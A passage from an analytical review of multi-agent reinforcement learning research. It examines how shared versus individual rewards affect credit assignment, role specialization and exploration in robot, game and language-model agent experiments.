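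On the other hand, the robots with shared rewards had mostly stopped changing their policies by the end of training, so they had not simply run out of time to learn. They may have settled on poor responses because some rewards were misleading. Balch could have tested this by starting all foragers with the same table, as in soccer, but does not report such a test. The correlation of −0.96 between diversity and performance does not resolve the question either, because the reward rule affected both.

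### The credit-assignment problem

Rewards can mislead an agent when it cannot tell which actions caused them. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. One version arises when the reward comes only after a series of actions. For example, a foraging robot that is rewarded only after it finds an object, grasps it and carries it to a bin has to learn which of these steps mattered. Reward shaping makes this easier by rewarding intermediate steps.

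Shared rewards add a second version of this problem, because an agent also has to learn which rewards its own actions helped produce. In a team of eight equally successful foraging robots, other robots make seven out of every eight deliveries that a robot is rewarded for. Each of these seven rewards makes the robot more likely to repeat whatever it was doing at the time.

A calculation shows how much this can slow learning. Suppose an agent's action A succeeds in 30 percent of trials and its action B in 20 percent, and each success adds 1 to the reward. With individual rewards, the agent needs about 150 trials of each action before the expected difference between their averages is twice its standard error. Now suppose the reward is the total for eight agents, and the other seven each succeed in 25 percent of trials regardless of what this agent does. The agent then needs about 1,200 trials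 of each action, and in a team of 100 it needs about 15,000. Using the team's average as the reward instead of the total doesn't change these numbers, because it shrinks the difference and the noise by the same factor.

The number of trials thus grows roughly in proportion to group size. The difference reward from the section on competition removes much of this noise.

The problem also depends on how much each robot has to learn. A soccer robot had to estimate only six values, one for each of three skills in two situations. A foraging robot had six skills and nine yes-or-no perceptions, so its table had up to 3,072 entries. This difference may be another reason the soccer teams could learn from a shared reward while the foraging teams had trouble.

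### A hundred agents learn when to copy

Ha and Jeong (2023), in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that controlled 100 agents on NK landscapes (described in the previous section) with N = 15 and K = 7. In each of 200 steps, every agent saw the solutions and payoffs of three randomly chosen others. For each of the 15 bits in the agent's next solution, the network then gave the probability that the bit would be 1. Each agent's reward was its own payoff.

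The landscape changed after every round of training, so that the network had to learn a general strategy. (When it always trained on the same landscape, it simply memorized the best solution.) Its behavior went through four stages:

| Training rounds | How the agents chose their next solution |
|---|---|
| Up to about 1,500 | At random, ignoring the other agents |
| From about 1,500 | They copied the most common solution they saw |
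| From about 2,500 | They copied the solution with the highest payoff |
| After about 3,000 | They increasingly copied the best solution only if it was better than their own, and otherwise tried a random one |

The trained agents earned an average payoff of 83.0, where the best solution on the landscape pays 100. The best of 12 fixed rules earned 77.5. That rule is very similar to what the network learned, since it also copies the best visible solution if it is better than the agent's own and otherwise tries a random one.

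One difference is that the trained agents copied imperfectly. On average, they set a bit to its value in the better solution with a probability of about 0.96. If this applied equally to all 15 bits, about half of their copies would contain at least one change, so the agents also searched near good solutions when they copied. Agents learned to copy more exactly (0.99) when the landscape changed every 50 steps, and less exactly (0.93) on a smoother landscape with twice as many steps. The networks trained in these two environments each did well in their own environment and significantly worse in the other.

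Ha and Jeong interpret the last stage as long-term cooperation. If everyone copies, nobody finds anything new, so the agents give up some selfish copying and explore in a way that also benefits others. They argue that a random solution is so unlikely to be an improvement that an agent would not try one without planning ahead.

The experiment's design allows a simpler explanation. According to the appendix, each agent compares its new solution with its current one and keeps whichever has the higher payoff. An agent that is already doing at least as well as the three others it can see gains nothing by copying them. A random solution might be better, and the agent loses nothing if it isn't. Exploring is therefore the best choice for such an agent even if it is selfish, however small the chance of success.

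This assumes that agents earn the payoff of the solution they keep, as the main text suggests. The appendix describes the reward as the payoff of the solution the network "produced", which could also mean the solution tried before the comparison. If so, failed trials would reduce the agents' rewards. In the ten-agent example from the first section, by contrast, an agent that tests a bad design clearly loses a round of good payoffs.

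The usual harm from copying also matters less with random search, because an agent can find a solution anywhere on the landscape, even if all 100 agents hold the same one.

When the reward was the group's average payoff, the agents did not learn to copy at all. This is expected given the credit-assignment problem, since an agent's own payoff made up only 1 percent of its reward. Ha and Jeong suggest that a central controller might do better, although it would have to choose 1,500 bits at once. The failure shows that this learning method could not use a shared reward in the time available, but it is little evidence of how agents would divide the exploring if they did learn.

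Copying could be hard to learn even with individual rewards. On a more rugged landscape with K = 11, the agents were still choosing at random after nearly 4,500 rounds of training. They learned to copy if they trained on a smoother landscape first.

### What a common policy can and cannot show

All 100 agents in this experiment ran the same network, so an agent's role depended on how its payoff ranked against those of the three others it saw. It explored when none of theirs was higher. If all payoffs are different, an average of 25 agents explore at any time. As a good solution spreads, more agents tie for the best payoff and explore, and once all 100 have it, they all explore. When one of them finds something better, the agents that see it go back to copying.

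These roles depend on the agent's situation. Because the agents share parameters, none can become a permanent free rider while another becomes a permanent explorer, so the experiment cannot show whether individual rewards would lead to such roles. Parameter sharing does not make the agents unselfish, because training credited each agent's actions with that agent's own payoffs and treated the other agents as part of the environment.

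Amir and colleagues found that agents sharing a policy can still act differently if they observe enough. A measured difference in behavior may therefore come from what agents observe rather than how they are rewarded.

In *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry*, Pais (2026) tried to separate these two causes. Five units from the video game StarCraft II fought five computer-controlled opponents in a test environment called SMACv2. Each unit was randomly one of three types, and all five ran the same policy. With individual rewards, each unit received a share of the team's reward in proportion to the damage it had done. With shared rewards, each received the team average. In half of the training runs, Pais also hid each unit's own type from it.

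Pais measured action diversity as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of agents. The divergence is zero when two agents choose each action with the same probability, and it increases as their probabilities differ more. The table shows averages and standard deviations over three training runs.

| Unit's own type | Reward | Action diversity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Individual | 1.23 ± 0.06 | 48% ± 18 |
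| Visible | Shared | 1.07 ± 0.20 | 39% ± 7 |
| Hidden | Individual | 1.13 ± 0.08 | 39% ± 2 |
| Hidden | Shared | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 24% ± 7 |

Agents with individual rewards acted more differently from each other, the reverse of what Balch found. But the difference of 0.16 with visible types is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so three more runs could easily reverse it. The same is true with hidden types. The clearest difference is the 15-percentage-point gap in win rate with hidden types, which is about 3.6 times its standard error, but even this is uncertain with so few runs.

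Pais also tested how well a simple classifier could identify a unit's type from the network's internal state. It was right about 74 percent of the time when units could observe their type and 49 percent when they could not, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The reward rule made almost no difference to accuracy. Without the runs in which types were hidden, the 74 percent figure could have looked like evidence that individual rewards produce specialized roles.

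In a second environment, Tribal Village, 48 agents with the same policy gathered resources and built things. Action diversity was slightly higher with shared rewards (4.11 compared with 3.83). Agents with individual rewards scored 74 percent as high as a scripted strategy, and those with shared rewards scored 58 percent as high. These figures come from one selected policy for each reward rule, so they do not show how much results vary between training runs.

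### Why the four comparisons disagree

| Experiment | Policies | Diversity with shared instead of individual reward | Performance with shared instead of individual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer, four robots | Separate | Much higher | Better |
| Foraging, up to eight robots | Separate | Higher | Worse |
| NK landscape, 100 agents | One for all | Not measured | Worse, no copying |
| StarCraft, five units | One for all | Slightly lower, but uncertain | Lower, but uncertain |

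A shared reward covers everything that helps the team, but agents find it hard to learn from. Which of these matters more depends on what the individual reward leaves out. In soccer, the individual reward left out defending, which the team needed to win. In foraging, it left out very little, because a delivery counts the same for the team whoever makes it, so the shared reward mainly added noise. Damage in StarCraft is probably closer to the foraging case, since a team wins by destroying its opponents.

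The results for diversity also depend on whether the agents could learn different policies. Balch's robots had separate tables, so either noise or a real need for roles could lead them to different policies. In the other two experiments the agents shared one policy, and noise could only make it worse or more random.

On the NK landscape, the individual reward left out an important benefit of exploration, since an agent was not rewarded when others used its discovery. That omission matters less when failed trials lose an agent little or no reward, because the agent then still has a reason to explore. The theory predicts free riding when exploration reduces an agent's own reward and everyone can use the findings, but none of the four experiments clearly combines these conditions.

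### Innovators and imitators with separate policies

A simulation by the economists Chang and Harrington (2013) comes closer to that situation, although it has no version with shared rewards. In *Individual Learning and Social Learning*, they asked whether identical agents would specialize if each learned from its own successes. Each agent works on 24 tasks and has 16 possible methods for each. Four bits represent a method, so a full solution has 96 bits, and the agent's score is the number of bits that match the current best solution.

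In every period, an agent either innovates by trying a random method for one task or imitates by looking at another agent's method for one task. It adopts the method only if this raises its score. In the main version, the best solution changes by one bit in 20 percent of periods, so there is always something new to find. The agent learns from experience how often to innovate. Its probability of doing so is

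q = I / (I + S),

where I is one plus the number of its successful innovations so far, and S is one plus the number of its successful imitations. An agent with three successful innovations and one successful imitation innovates with a probability of 4/6, or 67 percent.

All agents started with the same solution and a 50 percent probability of innovating rather than imitating. In groups of two, their behavior often diverged until one mostly innovated and the other mostly imitated. Small early differences grew, as in the theory section, because an agent that innovated more gave the other more to copy.

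Chang and Harrington measured specialization by the chance that exactly one of two agents innovates in a given period, q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁). When attempts to innovate produced an idea 80 percent of the time and attempts to observe the other agent worked 20 percent of the time, the chance was 0.03, because both agents mostly innovated. When the two rates were 10 and 90 percent, the chance was 0.62.

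These figures alone don't show that the agents specialized, because two agents that both innovate half the time would score 0.5. In the main version, where every attempt produced an idea or an observation, the average was 0.49. A comparison of 100 runs gives better evidence of specialization, since the more one agent innovated, the less the other did. In groups of three, some runs ended with one main innovator and others with all three agents innovating about a third of the time.

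The learning rule also helps keep the roles in place. For an agent with five successes of each kind, another successful innovation raises q from 50 to about 54 percent. With 500 of each kind, it raises q by only 0.05 percentage points. Chang and Harrington chose not to use the rule's option to let old successes fade from memory. The roles might have been less permanent if they had.

The study tested 121 combinations of fixed probabilities for two agents to find out whether the division was good for the group. In the combination with the highest joint score, both agents usually innovated more than the agents that had learned from individual rewards. The shortfall was largest in the conditions that favored specialization. Individual rewards therefore sustained a division of exploratory labor but led to too little exploration, as in the models of free riding. This comparison shows what a planner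 would choose, which agents learning from a shared reward might not have found.

Chang and Harrington divided 20 agents into two halves and compared how often each half innovated. When innovation attempts worked 30 percent of the time and imitation attempts 70 percent, the correlation between the halves was −0.76. If one half innovated with a probability of 0.16, the other tended to do so with a probability of 0.08. That amounts to about 2.4 innovation attempts per period in the whole group. The negative correlation suggests that the total number of attempts varies less from run to run than how they are divided between the halves.

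These agents give up less by innovating than an agent in the ten-agent example gives up by testing a bad design. They never have to use a method that lowers their score, so they lose only the chance to imitate in that period. The problem also has no local peaks, because every correct bit adds one point whatever the other bits are. Copying therefore cannot trap the group on an inferior solution, and harms the group only by leaving less time to find new methods.

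### How quickly agents come to rely on each other

The agents in Chang and Harrington's simulation took many periods to settle into their habits. In *Learning Together, Better, Faster*, Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) examined how quickly agents can come to rely on others. In their model, the world is in one of two states, and an agent earns 1 for choosing the action that matches the state and −1 for choosing the other. The agent receives a noisy signal about the state, and this signal can be strong or weak. When two agents learn together, a coin flip decides who acts first, and the second agent sees the first agent's choice as well as its own signal.

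The learning rule multiplies the probability of each action by exp(αR), where R is the action's expected reward and α is 0.25, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If an agent chooses two actions equally often and their expected rewards are 0.6 and −0.6, it chooses the better action 57 percent of the time after one step. Agents with an internal model of the environment can apply this rule to every situation in every step, while agents without a model adjust more slowly when they rarely meet a situation or rarely try an action.

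When the two states were equally likely and signals were not too clear, the second agent learned to follow the first if its own signal was weak and disagreed with the first agent's choice. Otherwise it followed its own signal. Learning together raised average rewards by up to 14 percent compared with learning alone. Agents with an internal model learned about twice as fast together as alone. Agents without a model took longer together than alone to settle on a final policy, but they reached most of a lone agent's eventual reward in about the same time as a lone agent did.

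Reliance on others is mostly harmless here because agents receive their signals for free, and the agent that acts first has nobody to copy. The coin flip also keeps either agent from always being the follower. But the advantage of learning together shrank in some cases where one state was somewhat more likely than the other. When signals were very noisy, the first agent learned to ignore weak signals that pointed to the less likely state, so the second agent could learn less from its choice. The first agent earned nothing from the second one's success, so it had no reason to make its choice more informative. Barfuss and colleagues did not test whether a shared reward would change this.

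### Learning to avoid competitors

Individual rewards can also teach agents to avoid each other's finds if crowding lowers payoffs. Bahçeci, Katila and Miikkulainen (2023), in *Evolving Strategies for Competitive Multi-Agent Search*, studied eight agents on NK landscapes with K = 3. The first few visits to a solution raised its payoff and those of nearby solutions, as in a growing market, but further visits lowered them, as in a saturated one.

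Agents could store what they found in a public memory, which all eight could use, or in a private one. At each step, an agent started from the best solution in one of the two memories. It either tested one-bit changes or made a long jump by changing at least half of the bits. Its strategy consisted of the probabilities of these choices. Seven agents used a fixed strategy, while a computer program improved the eighth agent's strategy over 500 generations, keeping the versions that earned the highest average payoff.

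When the other seven agents used public finds, the eighth mostly evolved to search from its own private finds. When the others used only private finds, it did equally well with public or private memory, since no other agent was using the public one. Bahçeci and colleagues conclude that the agent evolved to take advantage of being different from its competitors. With N = 20, there was plenty of space, and the evolved agent mostly searched near good solutions it already had. With N = 10, payoffs soon fell everywhere, and it mostly made long jumps.

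The one exception occurred with N = 10 and competitors that made long jumps from public finds, when the eighth agent also evolved to use public finds. The competitors were already visiting almost every area, so the agent could hardly avoid them. Starting from public finds meant that it returned less often to areas it had crowded itself, which outweighed the additional overlap with the others.

The experiment confirms that crowding can give a single agent a strong incentive to search differently. But the eighth agent's advantage depended on how its competitors behaved, and they never adapted. If all eight had evolved private strategies, none could have gained by avoiding a public memory that the others weren't using either. Bahçeci and colleagues did not test how widely such a group would spread out, or whether its members would keep different strategies.

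## What shared rewards teach a team about roles

Balch's soccer robots developed useful roles under a shared reward, while much of the differences among the foraging robots seemed to serve no purpose. A shared reward gives agents a reason to take different roles only if the group scores higher when they do, which depends on how the group's score is calculated. Even when roles would help, agents still have to discover them, and in several experiments they learned lower-scoring behavior instead.

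### When specialists raise the group's score

Amir and colleagues worked out which reward formulas favor specialists. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One formula combines the agents' efforts on each task into a task score, and another combines the task scores into the reward that every agent receives. The advantage of specialists is the difference between the highest reward any team can earn and the highest reward a team can earn when all its agents divide their effort in the same way.

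In a simple example, two agents share two tasks. Each task's score is the largest effort that either agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the mean of the two scores. If each agent puts all its effort into a different task, both tasks score 1 and the team's reward is 1. In a uniform team, both agents put a share c of their effort into the first task and 1 − c into the second. The tasks then score c and 1 − c, so the team's reward is 1/2 for any c, which is 1/2 less than with specialists.

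If a task's score is the mean effort instead of the largest, two specialists give each task a mean effort of 1/2, so the team scores 1/2, the same as a uniform team. The agents no longer have a reason to differ, even though they still share the reward.

The two formulas respond differently when the same total effort is spread less evenly. Efforts of 1 and 0 have the same total as efforts of 0.5 and 0.5, but the largest effort is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A formula is called Schur-convex if its value never falls when the same total is spread less evenly, and Schur-concave if its value never rises. The largest effort is Schur-convex, the smallest effort is Schur-concave, and the mean is both.

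Amir and colleagues proved that a team gains nothing from specialists if the task scores are Schur-concave. If every agent adopts the team's average allocation, each task still receives the same total effort, now spread evenly, so no task score falls. Specialization does help if task scores strictly rise as effort becomes less even and the reward rises with every task score. A uniform team that splits its effort across tasks can then increase its reward by having agents concentrate on single tasks while keeping each task's total effort the same.

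Taking different roles does not help, however, when the best uniform team puts all its effort into one task. Suppose each agent contributes the square of its effort to a task, and the reward is the sum of all contributions. An agent that splits its effort evenly between two tasks contributes 0.25 to each, or 0.5 in total, while an agent that concentrates on one task contributes 1. Two agents that each concentrate on one task therefore score 2, whether they choose the same task or different ones.

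The gain from specializing also depends on the formula that combines the task scores. If only the highest task score counts, both agents can work on one task and score 1, so specialists gain nothing. If only the lowest counts, the team has to cover both tasks, and specialists again gain 1/2. The table includes the gains agents reached by learning from the shared reward, averaged over nine training runs.

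| Score of a task | Team's reward | Best uniform team | Best team if agents can differ | Gain after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effort | Mean task score | 0.5 | 1 | 0.496 |
| Largest effort | Lowest task score | 0.5 | 1 | 0.504 |
| Largest effort | Highest task score | 1 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Mean effort | Mean task score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000 |
| Smallest effort | Highest task score | 1 | 1 | −0.003 |

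The top row matches the earlier search for a prize in one of two boxes, if both boxes are equally likely to hold it. A second agent that opens the same box adds nothing. Two agents that each toss a coin to choose a box find the prize 75 percent of the time, which is better than a uniform team, because they sometimes open different boxes. With ten agents and ten equally likely boxes, random choice succeeds 65 percent of the time, and an agreed assignment of one box to each agent always succeeds.

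Specialists lose this advantage if an option requires several agents. For example, if a find counts only after two agents have confirmed it, two agents that try different options score nothing. Specialists also gain nothing if time does not matter, since two agents can try the first option together and then the second.

The benefit of specializing also depends on whether agents can split their effort. Suppose two agents share two tasks, each task's score is their mean effort on it, and the team's score is the lower of the two. If both agents divide their effort evenly, they score 1/2, the same as two specialists. But if each agent must choose a single task, as when it can test only one design per round, two agents that choose the same task score 0, and specialists score 1/2 more.

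Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, also found that whether specialists or generalists make the better team depends on the task. Their specialists, however, are agents that can interpret the actions of only a few others.

### Learning agents and what they can observe

The model assumes that agents commit their effort once and can choose any allocation. Amir and colleagues also tested its predictions on simulated agents that had to move around. They compared teams in which each agent had its own policy network with teams in which all agents shared one.

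In one task, two agents moved toward two goals, and an agent's effort on a goal depended on how close it was. Separate networks had a clear advantage over a shared one (a gain of 0.21) when each goal's score was the larger of the two agents' efforts and the team's reward was the lower of the two goal scores. When the team's reward was instead the mean goal score, the gain was 0.12 and varied more between training runs. The gain was close to zero or slightly negative for the other seven combinations of formulas. Under the formulas that most favored specialists, agents with a shared network headed for the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks went to one goal each.

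The results were similar in a game of tag with two chasers and two fugitives. When the team scored only after catching both fugitives, chasers with separate networks split up, while those with a shared network concentrated on one fugitive.

Separate networks can also slow a team's learning. In a one-step game with eight agents and eight tasks, the team scored 1 if all agents chose the same task and 0 otherwise. After 12 million training steps, teams with separate networks scored 0.75 less on average than teams with one network. Agents with separate networks each have to learn the common choice, whereas a shared network makes them agree from the start. The theory predicts no difference between the best teams of each kind, and Amir and colleagues report that longer training removes the gap.

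In the task with two goals, separate networks lost their advantage once agents could observe enough. Amir and colleagues gave the agents a sensor that detected other agents within a certain distance, and the advantage shrank as they increased the sensor's range. The shared reward still favored different behavior, but situational roles were enough to produce it.

*Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method in which all agents start from a shared team policy, and an additional network modifies it in response to events. For example, when one drone in a search team loses power, the others should cover more ground, whichever drone it was.

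Amir and colleagues also had a program adjust the two formulas to make the advantage of separate networks as large as possible. In the task with two goals, the program made task scores more sensitive to the largest effort and the team's reward more sensitive to the lowest task score, as the theory predicts.

These results show which rewards make it worthwhile for agents to take different roles. Amir and colleagues point out that the results do not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best division of work.

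### Imposing a set level of difference

Agents often fail to find a useful way to divide work on their own. One remedy is to add a reward for behaving differently from one another, but they may then pursue that reward and neglect the task. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead built a fixed amount of difference into the policies and left the reward unchanged.

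Each agent's policy is the sum of a part that all agents share and a deviation of its own:

πᵢ(o) = π(o) + (D* / D) dᵢ(o).

Here o is what the agent observes, π(o) is the shared part and dᵢ(o) is agent i's deviation. D is the behavioral diversity of the deviations, defined in the first section, and D* is the level the researcher wants. If the deviations are 0.1 apart on average and D* is 0.3, the method triples every deviation. Setting D* to zero turns the method into ordinary parameter sharing.

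Because D* sets only the average difference between agents, they still learn where to differ. When two agents had to reach different goals, they differed most between the goals, where they had to move in opposite directions, and acted alike where both goals lay in the same direction.

Bettini and colleagues tested the method on tasks with a shared reward:

- In Dispersion, four agents started in the center and earned a reward only when one of them ate a piece of food. Agents with a shared policy went from piece to piece as a group. Agents with separate, unconstrained policies learned to spread out, but two of them still sometimes pursued the same piece at the end of training. With a high level of imposed diversity, the team learned the best policy and did so faster.
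- In Sampling, three agents collected samples from cells that paid only once. Unconstrained agents sometimes returned to cells that others had already visited. Agents with more imposed diversity each covered a separate area and earned more.
- In Tag, two agents earned a shared reward for every step in which they touched a third. Unconstrained agents reached a diversity of 0.3, and both simply ran after their target. When Bettini and colleagues imposed a diversity of 0.6, the agents learned to cut off its escape routes and almost doubled their reward.

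In Tag, the most informative of the three, the unconstrained agents could have earned more with the better strategies but never found them. A shared reward can thus favor a division of work that agents fail to learn, even when each has its own policy.

*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* applies the method to a harder exploration problem. Four agents start at the intersection of four corridors, one of which is three times as long as the shortest. They see only their immediate surroundings. All four receive a reward when any of them eats the food at the end of a corridor, but an agent gets no signal of progress before it arrives. Only teams with a high minimum level of diversity found the food in all four corridors.

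The experiment also included a shared policy that could observe each agent's number. It can send agent 1 down one corridor and agent 2 down another, so it could in principle match the diverse teams. It did better than a shared policy without numbers, but learned more slowly than the diverse teams and did not reach their score. The numbers make it possible for otherwise identical agents to act differently, but the policy still has to learn how to use them.

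Some of the differences that emerged were roles in the strict sense. In simulated soccer with five players per team, one agent became a goalkeeper, although it was physically identical to its teammates. When the researchers gave its policy the observations of its teammates, it still chose to move toward its own goal, so its behavior did not depend on where it stood. In another task, two linked agents of different sizes had to pass through two gaps, one of which became too narrow for the larger agent. Agents with separate policies learned to send the larger agent through the wider gap, but agents with a shared policy never did. The agents with separate policies kept this ability while both gaps were wide again, and used it immediately when one narrowed a second time.

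The main difficulty is choosing the level of diversity. In soccer with two players per team, a level of 0.2 worked best for agents that could not kick, while 0.1 and 0.5 did worse. Bettini and colleagues acknowledge that the choice requires some knowledge of the task. They suggest searching for a good level by training repeatedly, or setting only an upper or lower limit. Most of the tasks also rewarded agents for spreading out, so it is unsurprising that more diversity usually helped.

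None of these experiments compared shared with individual rewards on the same task.

### Paying agents for influencing others

Designers can also leave rewards mostly individual and add a bonus for helping others explore. Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PIMAEX* on a task for four agents. Each agent has a production line that at first makes one item every ten steps, and the agent earns a point for each of its own items it consumes. Exploring earns nothing directly, but after every 2,000 successful explorations by the group, all four lines make one more item every ten steps, up to five. An exploration is certain to succeed only if at least two agents explore at the same time.

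Agents that earned only their own points did not learn a successful policy and got worse during training. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations did better. PIMAEX adds a reward for influence.

In every step, each agent sends the others a message. To measure how much agent j influences agent k, the program compares k's action probabilities after j's actual message with the average over the other messages j could have sent. For each other agent k, agent j then receives

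α · Iⱼₖ + β · Iⱼₖ · rₖ + γ · Vⱼₖ,

where Iⱼₖ is j's influence on k's action, rₖ is k's own reward including its curiosity bonus, and Vⱼₖ is how much the message raises the reward that k can expect in the future. The α term pays for any influence. The β term pays more if the influenced agent then earns points or reaches an unfamiliar situation.

This reward trains only the agents' messages. Agents still learn to choose between consuming and exploring from their own points and their own curiosity bonus.

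Kölle and colleagues tested each term separately. Teams with the β term earned the most in total and varied least between episodes. Two of their agents did most of the exploring, while the other two mostly consumed. Teams with the α term explored the most, although their agents received nothing for each other's discoveries. Rewarding agents for each other's discoveries therefore seems to have improved how teams used their exploration without increasing how much they explored.

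The task did not require the apparent division of exploratory labor between explorers and consumers. Even at the highest production level, an agent makes only five items in ten steps. Because failed explorations carried no penalty in this experiment, every agent could consume all its items and explore in the other five steps without losing anything, so a team would not need separate roles.

Agents without a bonus may have done so badly because the long delay between exploring and receiving more items makes it hard to learn that exploring helps. Free riding probably does not explain it, because agents lost nothing by exploring in idle steps and so had little to gain by leaving it to others.

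The evidence is also limited to one task, with three training runs per method and no shared-reward version. It suggests that agents with mostly individual rewards can learn to divide their exploration, but not that they needed the influence reward because their own interests conflicted with the group's.

### Avalon-M1: one reward for a team of language-model agents

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, November 2026) reports the results of training a team of language-model agents on a single shared reward. The model has 120 billion parameters. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists, giving each a title, a description of its role and a set of tools. The agents share files, post on a message board and can read each other's work. All the agents run the same weights, so a specialist differs from the others only in what it has read and written.

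The team's reward is the total that all its agents earn on the task before time runs out. The training program compares this total across groups of 16 attempts at the same task. If a team beats its group's average, the program makes everything its agents wrote more likely, whether or not it helped. The only individual component of the reward is a small penalty for faulty tool calls.

Credit assignment should be hard with so many agents and so much text. Zarov and colleagues dealt with this mainly by using a lot of data, starting with 200 groups of attempts per training step and later using up to 900. Over 200 steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. A shared reward was therefore enough for useful learning, without any estimate of each agent's contribution.

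The chief executive also changed whom it hired. The table shows changes in each role's share of hires, in percentage points.

| Field | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Building −25.8, verification +13.5, lead roles +11.5 | Building −7.7, verification +5.1, lead roles +4.8 |
| Science | Research −14.3 | Research −17.7, writing +9.3, verification +9.0 |
| Deep research | Research −10.9, verification +6.4 | Research −11.5, verification +7.4, writing +5.5 |

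The 14.3-point fall in science occurred in nine of ten training environments. Teams also planned their work differently when building software from scratch. The share of opening plans that gave each agent its own component fell from 71 to 36 percent, while the share in which one agent did most of the building and others tested and reviewed rose from 22 to 49 percent. The share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent.

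The fall in research roles does not show that the teams explored less. Roles are only job titles, and an agent hired to verify a result may find a better one along the way. The figures are also shares, so the number of researchers could have stayed the same if teams grew. Zarov and colleagues gave teams a reason to grow by penalizing them for hiring fewer agents than their budget allowed. Testing whether exploration fell would require counting the distinct hypotheses or methods each team tried.

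The experiment also doesn't show that the shared reward caused these changes. It included no group of agents trained on individual rewards and no comparable training run with single agents. Individually rewarded agents might also have hired more reviewers if reviews helped each of them score. The time limit rose from two hours to just over five during training, which could have favored different teams. But most of the same changes appeared on held-out tasks, where the limit was fixed at 12 hours, so the longer limit in training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

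The experiment also provides limited evidence about drift because the chief executive assigns roles at the start and can fire agents or hire new ones, so specialists do not have to divide the work among themselves. An individually rewarded explorer might drop its role and copy a colleague, but these agents have no separate rewards to gain by doing so. Zarov and colleagues note that the imposed hierarchy, the small set of examples used before reinforcement learning and the model's original training data may all have shaped the roles. That training data presumably included a great deal about how human companies organize their work.

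Zarov and colleagues compared teams of up to eight specialists with eight copies of the trained model that worked independently, after which another copy chose the best of their answers. Over 14 benchmarks, the average scores of the two approaches were less than a point apart, but the teams needed on average less than 60 percent of the independent agents' time. The teams did better where the work could be divided, as on JobBench, a test of professional tasks (37.0 compared with 25.2 percent). The independent agents did better on a test of finding hard-to-locate information (35.8 compared with 28.0 percent), where one of eight separate attempts often succeeds and the copy choosing among them can recognize it.

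The value of adding specialists also depended on the task. For a team with N specialists, the amount of code written grew roughly as N^0.66 in environments that allowed many strategies and as N^0.31 in environments with a fixed target. Eight specialists thus wrote about 3.9 times as much code as one in the open-ended environments and 1.9 times as much in the fixed-target ones. This difference fits the idea that additional agents contribute more when there are more directions to pursue, although more code is not necessarily better code.

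Agents trained on a shared reward did not reliably cooperate when their rewards were individual. At several points during training, Zarov and colleagues tested the model in a public goods game, where each agent does best by keeping its money and the group does best if everyone contributes. The agents contributed an average of 49 percent of their money at step 50, 81 percent at step 100, 31 percent at step 150 and about half at the end. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout.

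In another game, eight agents each chose between a safe payoff and a larger one that required at least six of them to take the risk together. The share that took the risk fell from 98 to 56 percent during training. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they did not become more openly selfish. They doubted that enough others would join them.

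## Language-model agents in controlled games and search tasks

The agents in the last two sections changed their behavior because a program adjusted their weights or tables after each reward. In most experiments with groups of language models, the weights stay fixed, so an agent can adapt only by reading a record of what has happened so far. The researchers describe the payoffs in the prompt and tell each agent to earn as much as it can.

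Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) used a typical setup in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*. They told 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash to maximize their personal scores. In each round, two connected agents each chose a letter. Each earned 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its total score and a record of its last two, five or ten interactions.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that a belief-based rule described the agents' choices well, which suggests that the agents learned differently from Balch's robots. Suppose an agent chooses M and its partner chooses Y. Under a reward-based rule, the agent becomes less likely to choose M, but its estimate for Y stays the same because it has not tried Y. Under a belief-based rule, it becomes more likely to choose Y because it expects others to choose Y again.

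For these agents, an individual reward is an instruction to pursue one's own score. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes its reward function as simulated by such a sentence in the prompt. Agents may not act on the instruction. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied a game in which a group must contribute enough money to avoid a possible loss. Several models could correctly identify the better of two choices at each level of risk, yet they kept contributing the same amount as the risk changed. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents in two economic games tended to cooperate instead of settling into the self-interested equilibrium, at least when the prompt covered several rounds and did not present the game as a pure contest. If such an agent explores for the benefit of its group, the stated payoffs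 may have little effect on that behavior.

### Six games with more or less to see

The copying example in the first section comes from an experiment by Ilami and Heydari, who ran 1,080 episodes across six games. In each episode, ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played 20 rounds. By default, each agent saw its own past choices and results and an anonymous summary of the group's last round. They then added as many as 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. With all 90 links, every agent could see every other agent's past actions.

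Welfare was measured as the total of all payoffs, with each round counting 5 percent less than the one before. In the number-guessing game, it was measured as the group's distance from its target instead, so values closer to zero are better.

| Game | What each agent decides | Welfare with no links | Welfare with 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Take a safe option or an unknown one | 1,823 | 2,031 |
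| Number guessing | Pick a number, so that the group's sum hits a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | Take a safe 12, or a 20 that pays only if all ten go for it | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | How many of 20 tokens to put in a common pool | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods with a threshold | The same, but the pool pays nothing until it is large enough | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Crowded bar | Go to a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than seven go | 192 | 125 |

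Welfare increased with the number of links in the discovery and number-guessing games and decreased in the bottom three games. It showed no clear trend in the stag hunt.

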